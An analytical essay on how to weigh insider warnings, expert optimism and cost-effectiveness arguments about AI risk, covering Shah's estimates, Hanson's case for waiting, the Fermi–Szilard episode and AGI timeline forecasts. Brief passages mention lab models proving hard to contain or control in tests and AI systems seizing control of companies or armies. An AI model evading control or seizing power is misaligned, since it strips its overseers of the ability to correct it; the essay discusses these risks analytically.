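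On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Such reports can reveal worries that a company would rather keep private. But "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, and the most outspoken employees may be the easiest for reporters to find.

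One way to weigh an insider's statement is to compare how likely they would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a manager would call a product safe 95 times in 100 if it were safe, and 90 times in 100 if it weren't. The assurance multiplies the odds of safety by 95/90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. Now suppose an engineer who could lose her job for speaking out would raise the alarm 60 times in 100 if the product were dangerous and 10 times in 100 if it were safe. Her warning multiplies the odds of danger by six. Warnings about AI are harder to interpret than warnings about O-rings, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. Coxon anticipated this objection and denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt", and the denial is more believable because Coxon had just given up the job.

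The risk insiders take by speaking out became part of the argument in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

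Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company has to protect some information, such as the details of a security flaw, and a safety researcher can mishandle it. But if other employees believe the three lost their jobs for being candid, they may become more guarded with evaluators, whether or not the belief is true. That would make the company look safer from outside without making it safer. The researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

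The public learns much of what it knows about AI from these same insiders. In October 2025, 53% of American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). In a poll reported eight days after Coxon resigned, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk of this (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The polls used different questions, so they don't measure a trend. They also don't independently confirm the employees' warnings, which had just been widely reported.

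Such answers also depend heavily on the format. In a survey connected with the forecasting tournament, people who estimated the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave figures about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Members of the public on the institute's 2026 panel put only a 35% chance on AI killing 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by 2050, yet most Americans in the YouGov poll called the destruction of humanity likely. The samples differed and YouGov's question set no such deadline, but many people probably say "likely" to express concern, without a probability in mind. Polls are better evidence of whether voters would support regulation than of how dangerous the models are.

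### Which experts to ask

People who know a design have a large advantage in judging whether it can fail, because that is a technical question. But whether companies and governments will respond in time is partly a question of history and economics, so Bergal wanted economists and sociologists to examine the reasons for hope given by her interviewees, who mostly had technical backgrounds.

The risk of catastrophe is the chance that a technology develops a dangerous fault multiplied by the chance that institutions fail to correct it. Suppose a computer scientist and an economist agree that there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will develop a fault capable of causing a catastrophe. The computer scientist thinks institutions would fail to correct it half the time, and the economist thinks they would fail one time in 50. Their estimates of catastrophe are then 15% and 0.6%, a 25-fold difference.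 Another year of research on neural networks might not bring their estimates closer, because they already agree on the chance of a fault. Some of the institute's 2026 forecasters disagreed in this way about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

An insider's confidence that "we would fix it" combines a technical judgement with a prediction about what companies and governments will do, and the two deserve different weight. Engineers at Arconic could have explained how the cladding panels on Grenfell Tower burned, but they could not have used that knowledge to predict whether the company would withdraw the panels or the government would ban them. A historian who had studied asbestos and leaded petrol would have been a better guide to that. But historians and economists can't tell whether an AI model that passes its tests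 has a hidden fault. Someone has to examine the model, preferably with full access to it and a salary that doesn't depend on the result.

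## If a hazard will probably be handled, how much is advance study still worth?

An optimist can be right about engineers and governments and still be wrong about where to put the next $100 million. Extra work matters mainly in the cases where the default response fails. Let p be the chance that the default response succeeds, d the chance that extra effort rescues a case in which it would have failed, and H the harm, measured here in lives. The number of lives the effort saves, on average, is then

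(1 − p) × d × H.

The first factor is the residual risk, and d is the share of it that the effort removes.

A hypothetical research programme costs $100 million and has a 1% chance of rescuing a failing response to a hazard that would kill a million people. If the hazard has a 50% chance of being handled without the programme, the programme saves 5,000 lives on average, at $20,000 each. If that chance is 90%, it saves 1,000, at $100,000 each, and if it is 99%, it saves 100, at $1 million each. Someone whose confidence rises from 50% to 99% should therefore value the programme one-fiftieth as much as before.

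Whether that steep discount rules out the programme depends on what else the money could buy. American regulators generally accept safety rules that cost up to about $13 million for each death they prevent, so the programme would be a bargain by their standard even if the hazard were 99% likely to be handled anyway. Charities that hand out bed nets against malaria save a life for roughly $5,000, which makes the programme a poor buy in comparison even if that likelihood is only 50%. It would lose to bed nets even if the default response were certain to fail, since it would then save 10,000 lives on average, at $10,000 each. It loses because $100 million buys only a 1% chance of a rescue, however confident one is in engineers.

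So a lot depends on d, which people argue about much less than p. Shah, in *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, reports one of the few estimates, from Paul Christiano. He thought that AI risk lowers the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut this to 5% because so few people were working on it. That is a d of 50%, though for a whole field rather than one programme. Shah describes AI risk as "still a very valuable area" in the summary, and "still" is fair because Christiano was one of the optimists.

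The value of d is hard to estimate because it concerns only the cases where capable people have tried and failed, and those are unlikely to be typical. Adam Gleave, another of the optimists, gave about a 10% chance that AI safety is so hard that any design not based on mathematical principles will be unsafe. If most failures would occur in that scenario, d depends on whether research can help with a problem that hard, and success with easier versions is little evidence that it can. It also depends on the cause of failure. Early research helped chemists explain the ozone hole, but more research would have done little for the residents of Grenfell Tower, because officials had not acted on the results they already had.

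Shah chooses work in much this way, favouring problems where he expects the default response to be weakest. He told Wiblin that if he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be finding ways to speed up governance, because he fears it won't keep pace with AI-assisted research.

Early work can also make a successful response cheaper, a benefit the formula leaves out. Americans spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug. If $100 million of testing in 1995 had cut that bill by 1%, it would have saved about $1 billion, ten times its cost, even if it had prevented no failures.

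### When effort shifts the odds

So far we have held d at 1% however likely the default response is to succeed, which is hard to believe at the extremes. A political party spends its leaflet money in marginal seats, because a few hundred extra votes won't change the result in a seat it will lose by 20,000. Likewise, if people are going to fail against a hazard by a wide margin, one more research programme will rarely change the outcome.

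A second model allows for this by assuming that effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying the odds by a constant is the same as adding a constant to their logarithm, ln(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians call the log-odds. The log-odds rise by 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit of p, so turning this round, a small addition s to the log-odds raises p by about

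s × p(1 − p).

The marginal value of advance study is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the hazard will be handled. This product is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.0099 when it is 99%.

To compare the two models, let the programme add 0.02 to the log-odds, which makes it worth the same 5,000 lives at 50%:

| Chance that the default response succeeds | Lives saved if d is always 1% | Lives saved if effort adds 0.02 to the log-odds |
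|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,900 | about 200 |
| 10% | 9,000 | about 1,800 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | about 1,800 |
| 99% | 100 | about 200 |

The choice of model hardly matters to someone who expects the hazard to be handled, though the second is slightly more favourable to early work. It matters a great deal to a pessimist. If the programme raises the odds of success by 2%, odds of 1 to 99 become 1.02 to 99, so the chance of success rises only from 1% to 1.02%. When the chance of success is already 99%, the odds of failure are so low that reducing them by 2% saves few people. By this calculation, the programme is worth the same for a nearly hopeless hazard as for a nearly solved one.

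If the second model is roughly right, disagreements about how likely disaster is affect priorities less than one would expect. Luke Muehlhauser once described many of the most worried researchers as 65% to 85% confident that superintelligent machines would lead to human extinction. Shah's estimate was 10%. If d is fixed, those researchers should value extra work 6.5 to 8.5 times as highly as Shah does. Under the log-odds model, they should value it about 1.4 to 2.5 times as highly, and the researchers at 85% should value it less than those at 65%. Nobody has the data to say which model fits AI better. A fixed d seems reasonable when people would fail because they lack one particular piece of knowledge, and log-odds when success takes a lot of work of many kinds.

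In a related argument, one reader of Shah's summary imagined that some possible worlds are "fragile", with a hundred separate threats that each cut the value of the future by 10%, while others are "robust" and have none. A fragile world keeps only about 0.003% of its value, so removing one threat achieves almost nothing. The reader concluded that someone who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should plan for a robust one. Another reader replied that if robust worlds turn out well whatever anyone does, effort is wasted there too. Both points are sound, and together they favour working on problems whose outcome is in doubt.

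A third reader pointed out that none of this makes a good outcome more likely. Someone who has fallen from a 90-storey building has the most to gain if there happens to be a net below, but will almost certainly hit the ground. Likewise, a good reason to plan for the hopeful case isn't evidence that someone will handle the hazard.

### What was Shah's 90% conditional on?

Using either model requires knowing whose work p already includes. Shah's 90%, the figure most often quoted for AI, has been described in at least three ways. In the interview with AI Impacts, Asya Bergal asked how likely a good outcome was without further "intervention by us doing safety research". Shah said 80% to 90%, then settled on 90%, though it felt "way too confident". The written summary changed the condition to no additional intervention "from current longtermists", and Bergal's later article shortened it to no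 additional intervention.

These are different claims, because "us" could mean the people on the call or everyone who does safety research, while "current longtermists" excludes one group, with thousands of other researchers, regulators and worried customers still at work on the problem. If the group isn't named, readers could easily take the 90% to mean that AI will be safe even if nobody does anything more, which Shah never said.

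When readers asked, Shah chose the version about longtermists. He thought that many groups argue for caution over any decision as important as building powerful AI, and that longtermists are only one of them. He put the risk at about 10% without longtermists' work and 5% with the work he expected them to do, though he called the 5% "very made up", even more so than the 10%. A surprisingly large extra effort might lower the risk to 3–4%. He then decided that he had allowed too little for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and raised the estimates to perhaps 15% without longtermists' work and 9% with it. His 90% chance of avoiding the risk without that work had therefore fallen to about 85% within months.

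Shah originally put p at 90% without longtermists and 95% with them. A foundation deciding whether to fund the longtermists' work should start from 90%. By these figures, the work removes five percentage points of extinction risk. The 95% figure already includes that benefit, so it isn't a reason to stop funding the work.

For a researcher considering whether to join, though, 95% is the right starting point, because the others will carry on either way. The researcher should also expect to achieve less than the early ones did. Shah guesses that the expected effort removes five percentage points of risk and that a large further effort would remove only one or two more.

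The same confusion can make two people seem to agree. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, the same as Shah's figure. But Ord's estimate allows for the possibility that humanity starts to take such risks very seriously, while Shah's assumes that one of the most worried groups does nothing more. Shah worked out that on similar terms his own figure was about 1 in 20 and Ord's about 1 in 5. He didn't think this fourfold difference was large, given how uncertain both were.

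Shah agreed with a critic that companies and governments will do less to prevent extinction than they should, because most of the harm would fall on other people, and he gave this as his reason for working on AI safety. He also thought that anyone who cared about everyone equally would presumably want the risk to be well below 1%. An optimist who puts the risk at 10% therefore still thinks it is more than ten times too high.

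### Counting the same crowd twice

A similar mistake is to discount a hazard twice, once because the remaining risk is small and again because many people are already working on it. Imagine a hazard that would have a 20% chance of killing a million people if nobody studied it, and has a 5% chance now that 1,000 researchers do. A funder estimates that another 100 researchers, at a cost of $100 million, would remove 1% of the remaining risk. That would save 500 lives on average, at $200,000 each. A colleague objects that the field is no longer neglected and divides the number of lives saved by ten, which raises the cost to $2 million per life.

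The funder's estimate already accounts for the work of other researchers, so the colleague's division by ten counts that work twice. The first 1,000 researchers reduced the risk from 20% to 5% and took the easiest problems, so the next 100 will remove only 1% of the remaining risk.

It is perfectly proper for a crowd to lower the estimate in two places, as long as it does so once in each. If the risk r falls as some power of the number of researchers N, so that r = k/Nᵃ, the next researcher removes a fraction a/N of it. The value of that researcher is

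r × (a/N) × H.

A large N reduces both r and a/N, and a/N is the same quantity as d. An estimate of d for the next researcher, rather than the average one, therefore already accounts for neglectedness.

People who argue that someone will handle a risk usually expect thousands of engineers to take up the problem once it becomes serious. They conclude that the risk is low and that early work will be redundant. Shah partly agreed, expecting extra longtermist effort to achieve less than one might hope, mainly because other people would do much of the easy work later.

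However, d concerns only the cases where the default response fails, and it can fail because the expected crowd of researchers never arrives or arrives too late. Suppose p is 90% and half of the failures happen for this reason. In that 5% of cases, the early researchers' work is nearly all that anyone has. The field may be crowded on average but almost empty in the cases that matter most to the calculation, so an estimate of d based on the average will be too low.

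### A remote possibility

Physicists had an argument of this kind over the atomic bomb. At the start of 1939, news reached America that a uranium nucleus splits in two when it absorbs a neutron. If the split also released new neutrons, these could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard recalled asking his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi to urge Enrico Fermi to keep the idea secret, and said that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" His account comes from tapes he made some twenty years after the events, which his widow helped to edit into *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968).

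Rabi didn't know why, so they went to Fermi's office to ask. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him there was a remote possibility, ten per cent, that he would die, he would get excited about it.

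Rabi didn't dispute Fermi's estimate of a one in ten chance of a nuclear chain reaction, but he objected to calling it "remote" and treating it as a reason to do nothing. As Szilard saw it, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's rule is sensible for a scientist deciding what to announce, but it is a poor way to decide what to guard against.

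Finding out more was also very cheap. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and got permission to experiment at Columbia University for three months. Once he had the radium and a block of beryllium, he and Walter Zinn needed one afternoon to detect the neutrons.

People tell this story because the remote possibility came true, and they don't tell stories about the nine in ten that don't, so the outcome alone doesn't show that Fermi's estimate was foolish. Inaction is harder to excuse, because ten such experiments would have cost only $20,000 and taken about ten afternoons. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of extinction from superhuman AI, criticises Fermi more strongly and questions where he got his ten per cent. It ends Rabi's exchange with the words "Fermi reconsidered", although Szilard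 remembered the disagreement as lasting throughout. But the article doesn't claim that every remote possibility deserves attention. It says that ten per cent isn't remote, and that a sufficiently remote danger "would simply not be worth thinking about".

### When is a probability too small?

Steven Pinker thinks that people who worry about extinction don't consider any risk too improbable to matter. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said they reason that extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born before the sun expands, or of vastly more people if humanity settles other solar systems. Multiplying even an infinitesimal risk by a number that large gives an enormous result.

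He is right that this reasoning could justify any expense. If H has no limit, (1 − p) × d × H can be arbitrarily large for any p below 1, and the formula is useless for setting priorities. The objection applies to a particular hazard only when the case for working on it depends on counting all those future people.

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has a 1% chance of rescuing a failing response, and we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today. If the residual risk is 10%, the programme saves eight million lives on average, at $12.50 each. If the residual risk is 1%, each life costs $125. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and at that risk each life costs about $330. The programme becomes less cost-effective than bed nets when the risk falls below 1 in 4,000, and it fails the regulators' standard below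 about 1 in 10 million.

On these assumptions, Pinker's objection fails for any risk above 1 in 4,000, because the benefit to people alive today is enough to justify the programme. Between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10 million, the programme is still better value than many safety rules, but some charities would do more good with the money. Below 1 in 10 million, only the benefit to future generations could justify it, and the objection is strong. If humanity might have 10,000 trillion descendants, counting them would move the bed-net threshold from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 5 billion. But nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 5 billion from one of 1 in 5 trillion, as the argument over Ron Fouchier's flu laboratory showed, so the answer would depend on a largely invented number.

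The thresholds also depend on d. If $100 million bought only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a rescue, the programme would need a residual risk of at least 1 in 40 to beat bed nets. At Shah's 10% it would easily do so, at $1,250 per life saved, but at the superforecasters' 0.38% each life saved would cost about $33,000. Sceptics who oppose funding AI safety research would often do better to argue that the research won't work than that the danger is tiny.

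Most of the people Pinker was criticising don't call the probabilities infinitesimal, as he did. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports what people who work in AI safety said when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. None of them gave a figure like one in a sextillion and then appealed to the septillions who might never be born, which would resemble Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it sensible to believe in God even if God is unlikely to exist. People who choose to work on a danger tend to think it is large, so these answers are weak evidence of the true risk. But they are good evidence that most of these people don't rely on the argument Pinker attacked.

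A tiny probability can also come from dividing a big project into small shares. If the residual risk is 10%, the programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting the disaster. Someone who gives it $100 funds a millionth of it, and so has about a one in a billion chance of making the difference. The whole programme is no more far-fetched than a flood barrier built for a once-in-a-thousand-years storm, where each taxpayer's share is just as small, even though the donor's chance sounds like one of Pinker's gerbils.

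To reject the original programme in favour of bed nets purely because others will handle the hazard, one would have to be more than 99.97% sure that they will. Few of the optimists who have given numbers go that far. Even the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later collaboration were only 99.88% sure that an AI catastrophe wouldn't happen. Shah said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95%, but he doubted that he would have said 99%.

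## Should the work start now or wait until the hazard is better understood?

A research programme can be worth its cost today but worth even more if it starts in ten years, so a good estimate of the lives it would save doesn't settle when to start. The economist Robin Hanson has made the fullest case for putting off most work on AI's dangers. In September 2019 he told interviewers that AI would be a big part of the world when it came and would then deserve a fair bit of effort, but that "probably now isn't the right time".

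### Hanson's reasons for waiting

Hanson argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that people will know more about AI later, so they will waste less effort on problems that never arise. They will also have more to spend, since $100 million invested at 5% a year above inflation grows to about $265 million in 20 years. Hanson thinks it usually makes sense to wait until a problem appears in some substantial form, and that anyone who wants to start sooner has to explain why this case is an exception.

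Hanson also doubts that anybody can do much useful safety work without a concrete design. The builders of a nuclear plant use the plans to ask what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke, and then consider pairs of faults. Hanson accepts this kind of anticipation, though most of the imagined accidents never happen. But the builders need plans to work from, just as engineers need a list of parts to analyse a car's brakes.

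Some researchers had told the interviewers that even if AI was far off, they could build up a field of experts in the meantime. Hanson replied that the time to build a field is "just before you want to use" it. He imagined people in the year 1000 being told to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, and argued that they could not have founded a useful field of nuclear strategy.

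The comparison depends on the accuracy of Hanson's estimate of how far away AI is. Studying nuclear war would have been absurd in the year 1000 but sensible in 1934, when Leó Szilárd patented the chain reaction. Hanson accepted this. He said that building a field makes sense when the time it takes roughly matches the time until people need it, and is crazy when the two differ by a factor of ten.

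Hanson wanted some researchers on the problem, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come. He said ten people might be enough and a hundred probably would be, perhaps with a tracking system to alert everyone else when AI got close. Fewer than a hundred people were doing such work in 2018 by Ben Garfinkel's count, so Hanson had little objection to the amount of research. He objected more to how much attention AI received from people who think seriously about the future, and wanted a book on the future in which AI risk took up one chapter out of 20.

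Hanson also feared that early alarms would discredit later ones. Enthusiasts for space colonisation have been announcing for fifty years that the time is now, and when it really is, people may be too used to them to listen. Hanson suggested that engineers lose credibility if they say a pipe will break soon and it holds, but not if they say only that it could break. That is a good reason to word warnings carefully, but a weak reason to delay quiet research. Even carefully worded warnings may be ignored. Hanson's own example of a field with sober experts was computer security, where he admitted that most firms ignore the warnings because they have more immediate business concerns.

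### Sudden progress

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when much of it comes in a few big jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that a single AI system might become overwhelmingly powerful so quickly that people could influence it only beforehand. Hanson thought this unlikely, but agreed that it would justify an early start, since nobody would know when the jump was coming.

One of his examples shows how much lumpiness matters. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it could arrive in one jump at any moment, the chance of it arriving is 0.5% each year, and about 4% over the eight years that a remedy might take. But if it needs thousands of small steps, it might take 200 years, give or take 10%, so nobody would have to begin an eight-year remedy for another 170 years.

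Hanson drew his evidence for small steps from the history of innovation. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards. In every academic field, the few most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a large single advance, but not an unusual one by the standards of the previous 70 years of computing. And if researchers had needed those 70 years to get halfway, they were unlikely to cover the other half in five.

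The forum reply *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* disputes the use of citations, arguing that their pattern is compatible with an occasional surprise. Mathematicians spread their citations much as other academics do, yet the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem, stayed open for about a century until Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, but until his proof nobody knew whether those ideas were on the right track or how many steps remained.

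Hanson made his case again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022). He expects many competing suppliers to improve their AI systems gradually, as happened with energy and transport. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. He compares an AI that seizes control of a company or an army to a coup, which owners and governments already know how to guard against, and he thinks liability insurance can cover cars and planes that get out of control. He asks why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable unless progress comes in unusually large jumps.

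One argument against waiting is that gradual progress can still be fast. As a commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* pointed out, Paul Christiano doesn't expect progress to come in large jumps but still worries about AI coups. When Hanson returned to the fear of a sudden jump in a 2023 essay, a reader similarly objected in *Linkpost What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) that many feared scenarios are slow. Hanson himself expects the change to be fast once it begins. In a recap of his views quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expects the world economy to go through a transition sometime in the next few centuries. It would last roughly a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. Anyone who waited for the transition to begin would have only about ten years to prepare before it was over.

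### Lead time and warning time

Whether ten years is enough depends on the lead time, which is how long the remedy takes to develop and put in place. The warning time is the time between the hazard becoming plain to those who must act and the harm occurring. Waiting for the warning is safe only if the warning time is longer than the lead time.

Suppose a technology will begin to do serious harm in 2040, the remedy takes eight years to prepare, and the danger becomes plain in 2037. If work starts then, the remedy will be ready in 2045, and people will be unprotected for five years. To finish in time, work would have had to start in 2032, while the evidence was still unclear. If the hazard kills 10,000 people a year, 50,000 people will die because of the delay. If it has a 2% chance each year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, the delay adds a nearly 10% chance of one.

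Now suppose the remedy takes three years and the danger becomes clear in 2032, eight years before the harm begins in 2040. Hanson's advice is right in this case, because work can start as late as 2037 and still finish in time, and starting in 2026 would protect nobody any sooner. A funder who has $100 million in 2026 and waits for the warning will have about $134 million in 2032, at the same 5%, and will know much more about what to spend it on. If the hazard turns out to be imaginary, the warning never comes and the funder keeps the money.

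The biologists at Asilomar could organise almost from scratch because they needed only months to write their rules. American cities needed much longer to standardise their fire hoses because, although they agreed on a coupling quickly, installing it everywhere was slow.

*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* describes how the gap might open even if AI develops slowly. In its scenario, systems get more powerful over ten or twenty years and their accidents get worse. After each accident, people try several repairs, which either don't work or make the systems less useful. Some countries regulate, while others hope that a more capable system will understand people better and solve the problem itself. In the post's words, "we're in a bad situation" if advanced AI takes N years and making it safe takes N + 5. Gradual development gives people a warning, but they may be able to reproduce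 a fault without knowing how to fix it.

Early work can also shorten the time needed to develop a response, which makes it safer to wait afterwards. British regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The developers could move quickly because others had spent decades on the method and researchers studying related viruses had learned how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Those researchers could not yet study the Covid virus itself, but they knew enough about coronaviruses to do most of the slow work in advance.

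### When choices become hard to reverse

The case for waiting also depends on people still being able to change a technology once they understand it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, doubted this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. For example, a common screw thread for fire hoses would have cost cities almost nothing when they bought their first hydrants.

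*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* raises the same concern about AI. Today's research helps determine which kind of advanced AI people eventually build, and some kinds may be harder to control than others. If a dangerous line of research is still decades from success, persuading everyone to try a different one seems feasible, but it is far too late once somebody has posted working code on the internet. However, people would have to know which line was dangerous, and Hanson argues that they can't tell early on.

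Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would be easy to correct, so that a mistake would matter less, rather than trying harder to predict the future. Much of this can be done with only a rough idea of the final design. A government can avoid depending on a single supplier, for instance, or require companies to keep a way of switching a system off. Hanson and Collingridge both distrust long-range forecasts, but Collingridge's remedy has to start before the technology becomes entrenched.

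### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord started from much the same concern as Hanson, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or solve something that ordinary researchers would have solved anyway. Later researchers may also have tools that make the job easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

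But other kinds of work gain from an early start. A movement preparing for the wrong danger should change course as soon as possible, and people who train early have longer to use their skills. An hour spent recruiting might well produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord thought labour spent on growth, or on finding a better direction, could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If both of his guesses are relative to an hour of research done later, recruiting in 2014 was worth a hundred times as much as research that year.

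Hanson thought it crazy to build the field early, but Ord wanted to do so for nearly the same reason that Hanson wanted to wait, which was that distant dangers are hard to foresee. Money, influence and trained people are useful whichever danger turns out to matter. A movement can't only recruit, though, and Ord accepted that it needs some real research early on to show that the risk is credible. He also mentioned serial depth, meaning that some work has to happen in stages, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so extra money at the last minute won't help much with it. He was least sure about this factor, because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

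In 2014, Ord recommended about a decade of growth and course-setting, followed by more research on specific risks. In a survey of 174 experts at the time, the median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Ord's decade ended in 2024, so by his timetable the research on specific risks would be due now even if forecasts had not since moved earlier.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) examines what changes when nobody knows the deadline. It compares work that would help if AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came in the 50 years after that. Nearly everyone thought AI was more likely to come in the later period. But if it comes then, many other people will have had time to work on the problem, whereas if it comes soon, only people working now can help.

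To weigh these considerations he assumed that when people have little idea how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher is worth a hundred times more in the smaller group. The value of work aimed at the early period, relative to the later one, is

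(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S).

Here S and L stand for soon and later, p is the probability that AI arrives in a given period, n is how well today's work fits the problem, and r is the total effort the problem will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute guessed the three ratios between the periods, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians implies that work on the early period is about 3.3 times as valuable as work on the later one.

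That calculation ignores the possibility that work attracts more work. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, so that a 1% increase today leaves the total 1% higher permanently. The result then depends only on the probabilities and on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, which makes work on the earlier period about 0.66 times (0.22 × 3) as valuable as work on the later one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

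The guesses varied so much that neither figure deserves much trust. In the first model, with the probabilities held at their median, the lowest guesses for the other two factors give 0.15 and the highest give about 20. Even so, an unlikely early deadline can deserve as much work as a likely late one. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people neglect the early case partly because they hate looking silly. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, the people who prepared for that will seem to have wasted their time 99 times in 100.

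In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave also predicted that hundreds of times more people would naturally be working on the problem nearer the critical time, with far better AI techniques. He took this as a reason to lay foundations that those people could use, instead of trying to solve everything now. If 100 early researchers work out which questions matter and which approaches fail, and this makes 10,000 later researchers 1% more productive, the benefit is the same as adding another 100 researchers at the critical time. But Gleave also thought that some technical problems might appear without much notice, and he wasn't sure whether anyone can deliberately steer a research community towards new questions.

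### Is human-level AI still a century away?

Hanson's advice depended heavily on when he expected human-level AI to arrive. In 2019 he thought it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He knew that AI researchers usually said 40 or 50 years, but he distrusted their estimates because they changed with the question. For example, when a survey asked how soon most people would lose their jobs, researchers gave dates about twice as far off.

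He was right about the inconsistency. In a more recent survey, which *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* summarises, researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but not of the full automation of labour until 2116. The second date is close to Hanson's century. But the inconsistency shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong, and forecasts from the first half of 2026 are mostly much earlier than 2116:

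| Forecaster | What the AI can do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens by 2100 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | All remote work | 2045 |
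| Toby Ord | Take over the world if its goals were wrong, while doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the slowest of these forecasts, but it still disagrees with Hanson. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such AI exists. If it does arrive by then, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039, eighty years before Hanson's century ends.

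The panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, AI could complete software tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected that to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. One release had roughly doubled the record, a sudden jump but far smaller than the hundredfold ones that Hanson said would change his mind.

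*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) found that nearly all the forecasters it tracked moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that all who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts slightly earlier in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and was somewhat more confident in them because its modelling and evidence had improved.

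Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that these forecasts probably won't converge until the events are upon us, so waiting for agreement would probably leave only the bluntest responses. His own 80% range runs from 3 years to 100, so he doesn't rule out Hanson's century. But the possibility of a long wait doesn't justify planning for only that case, just as a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't.

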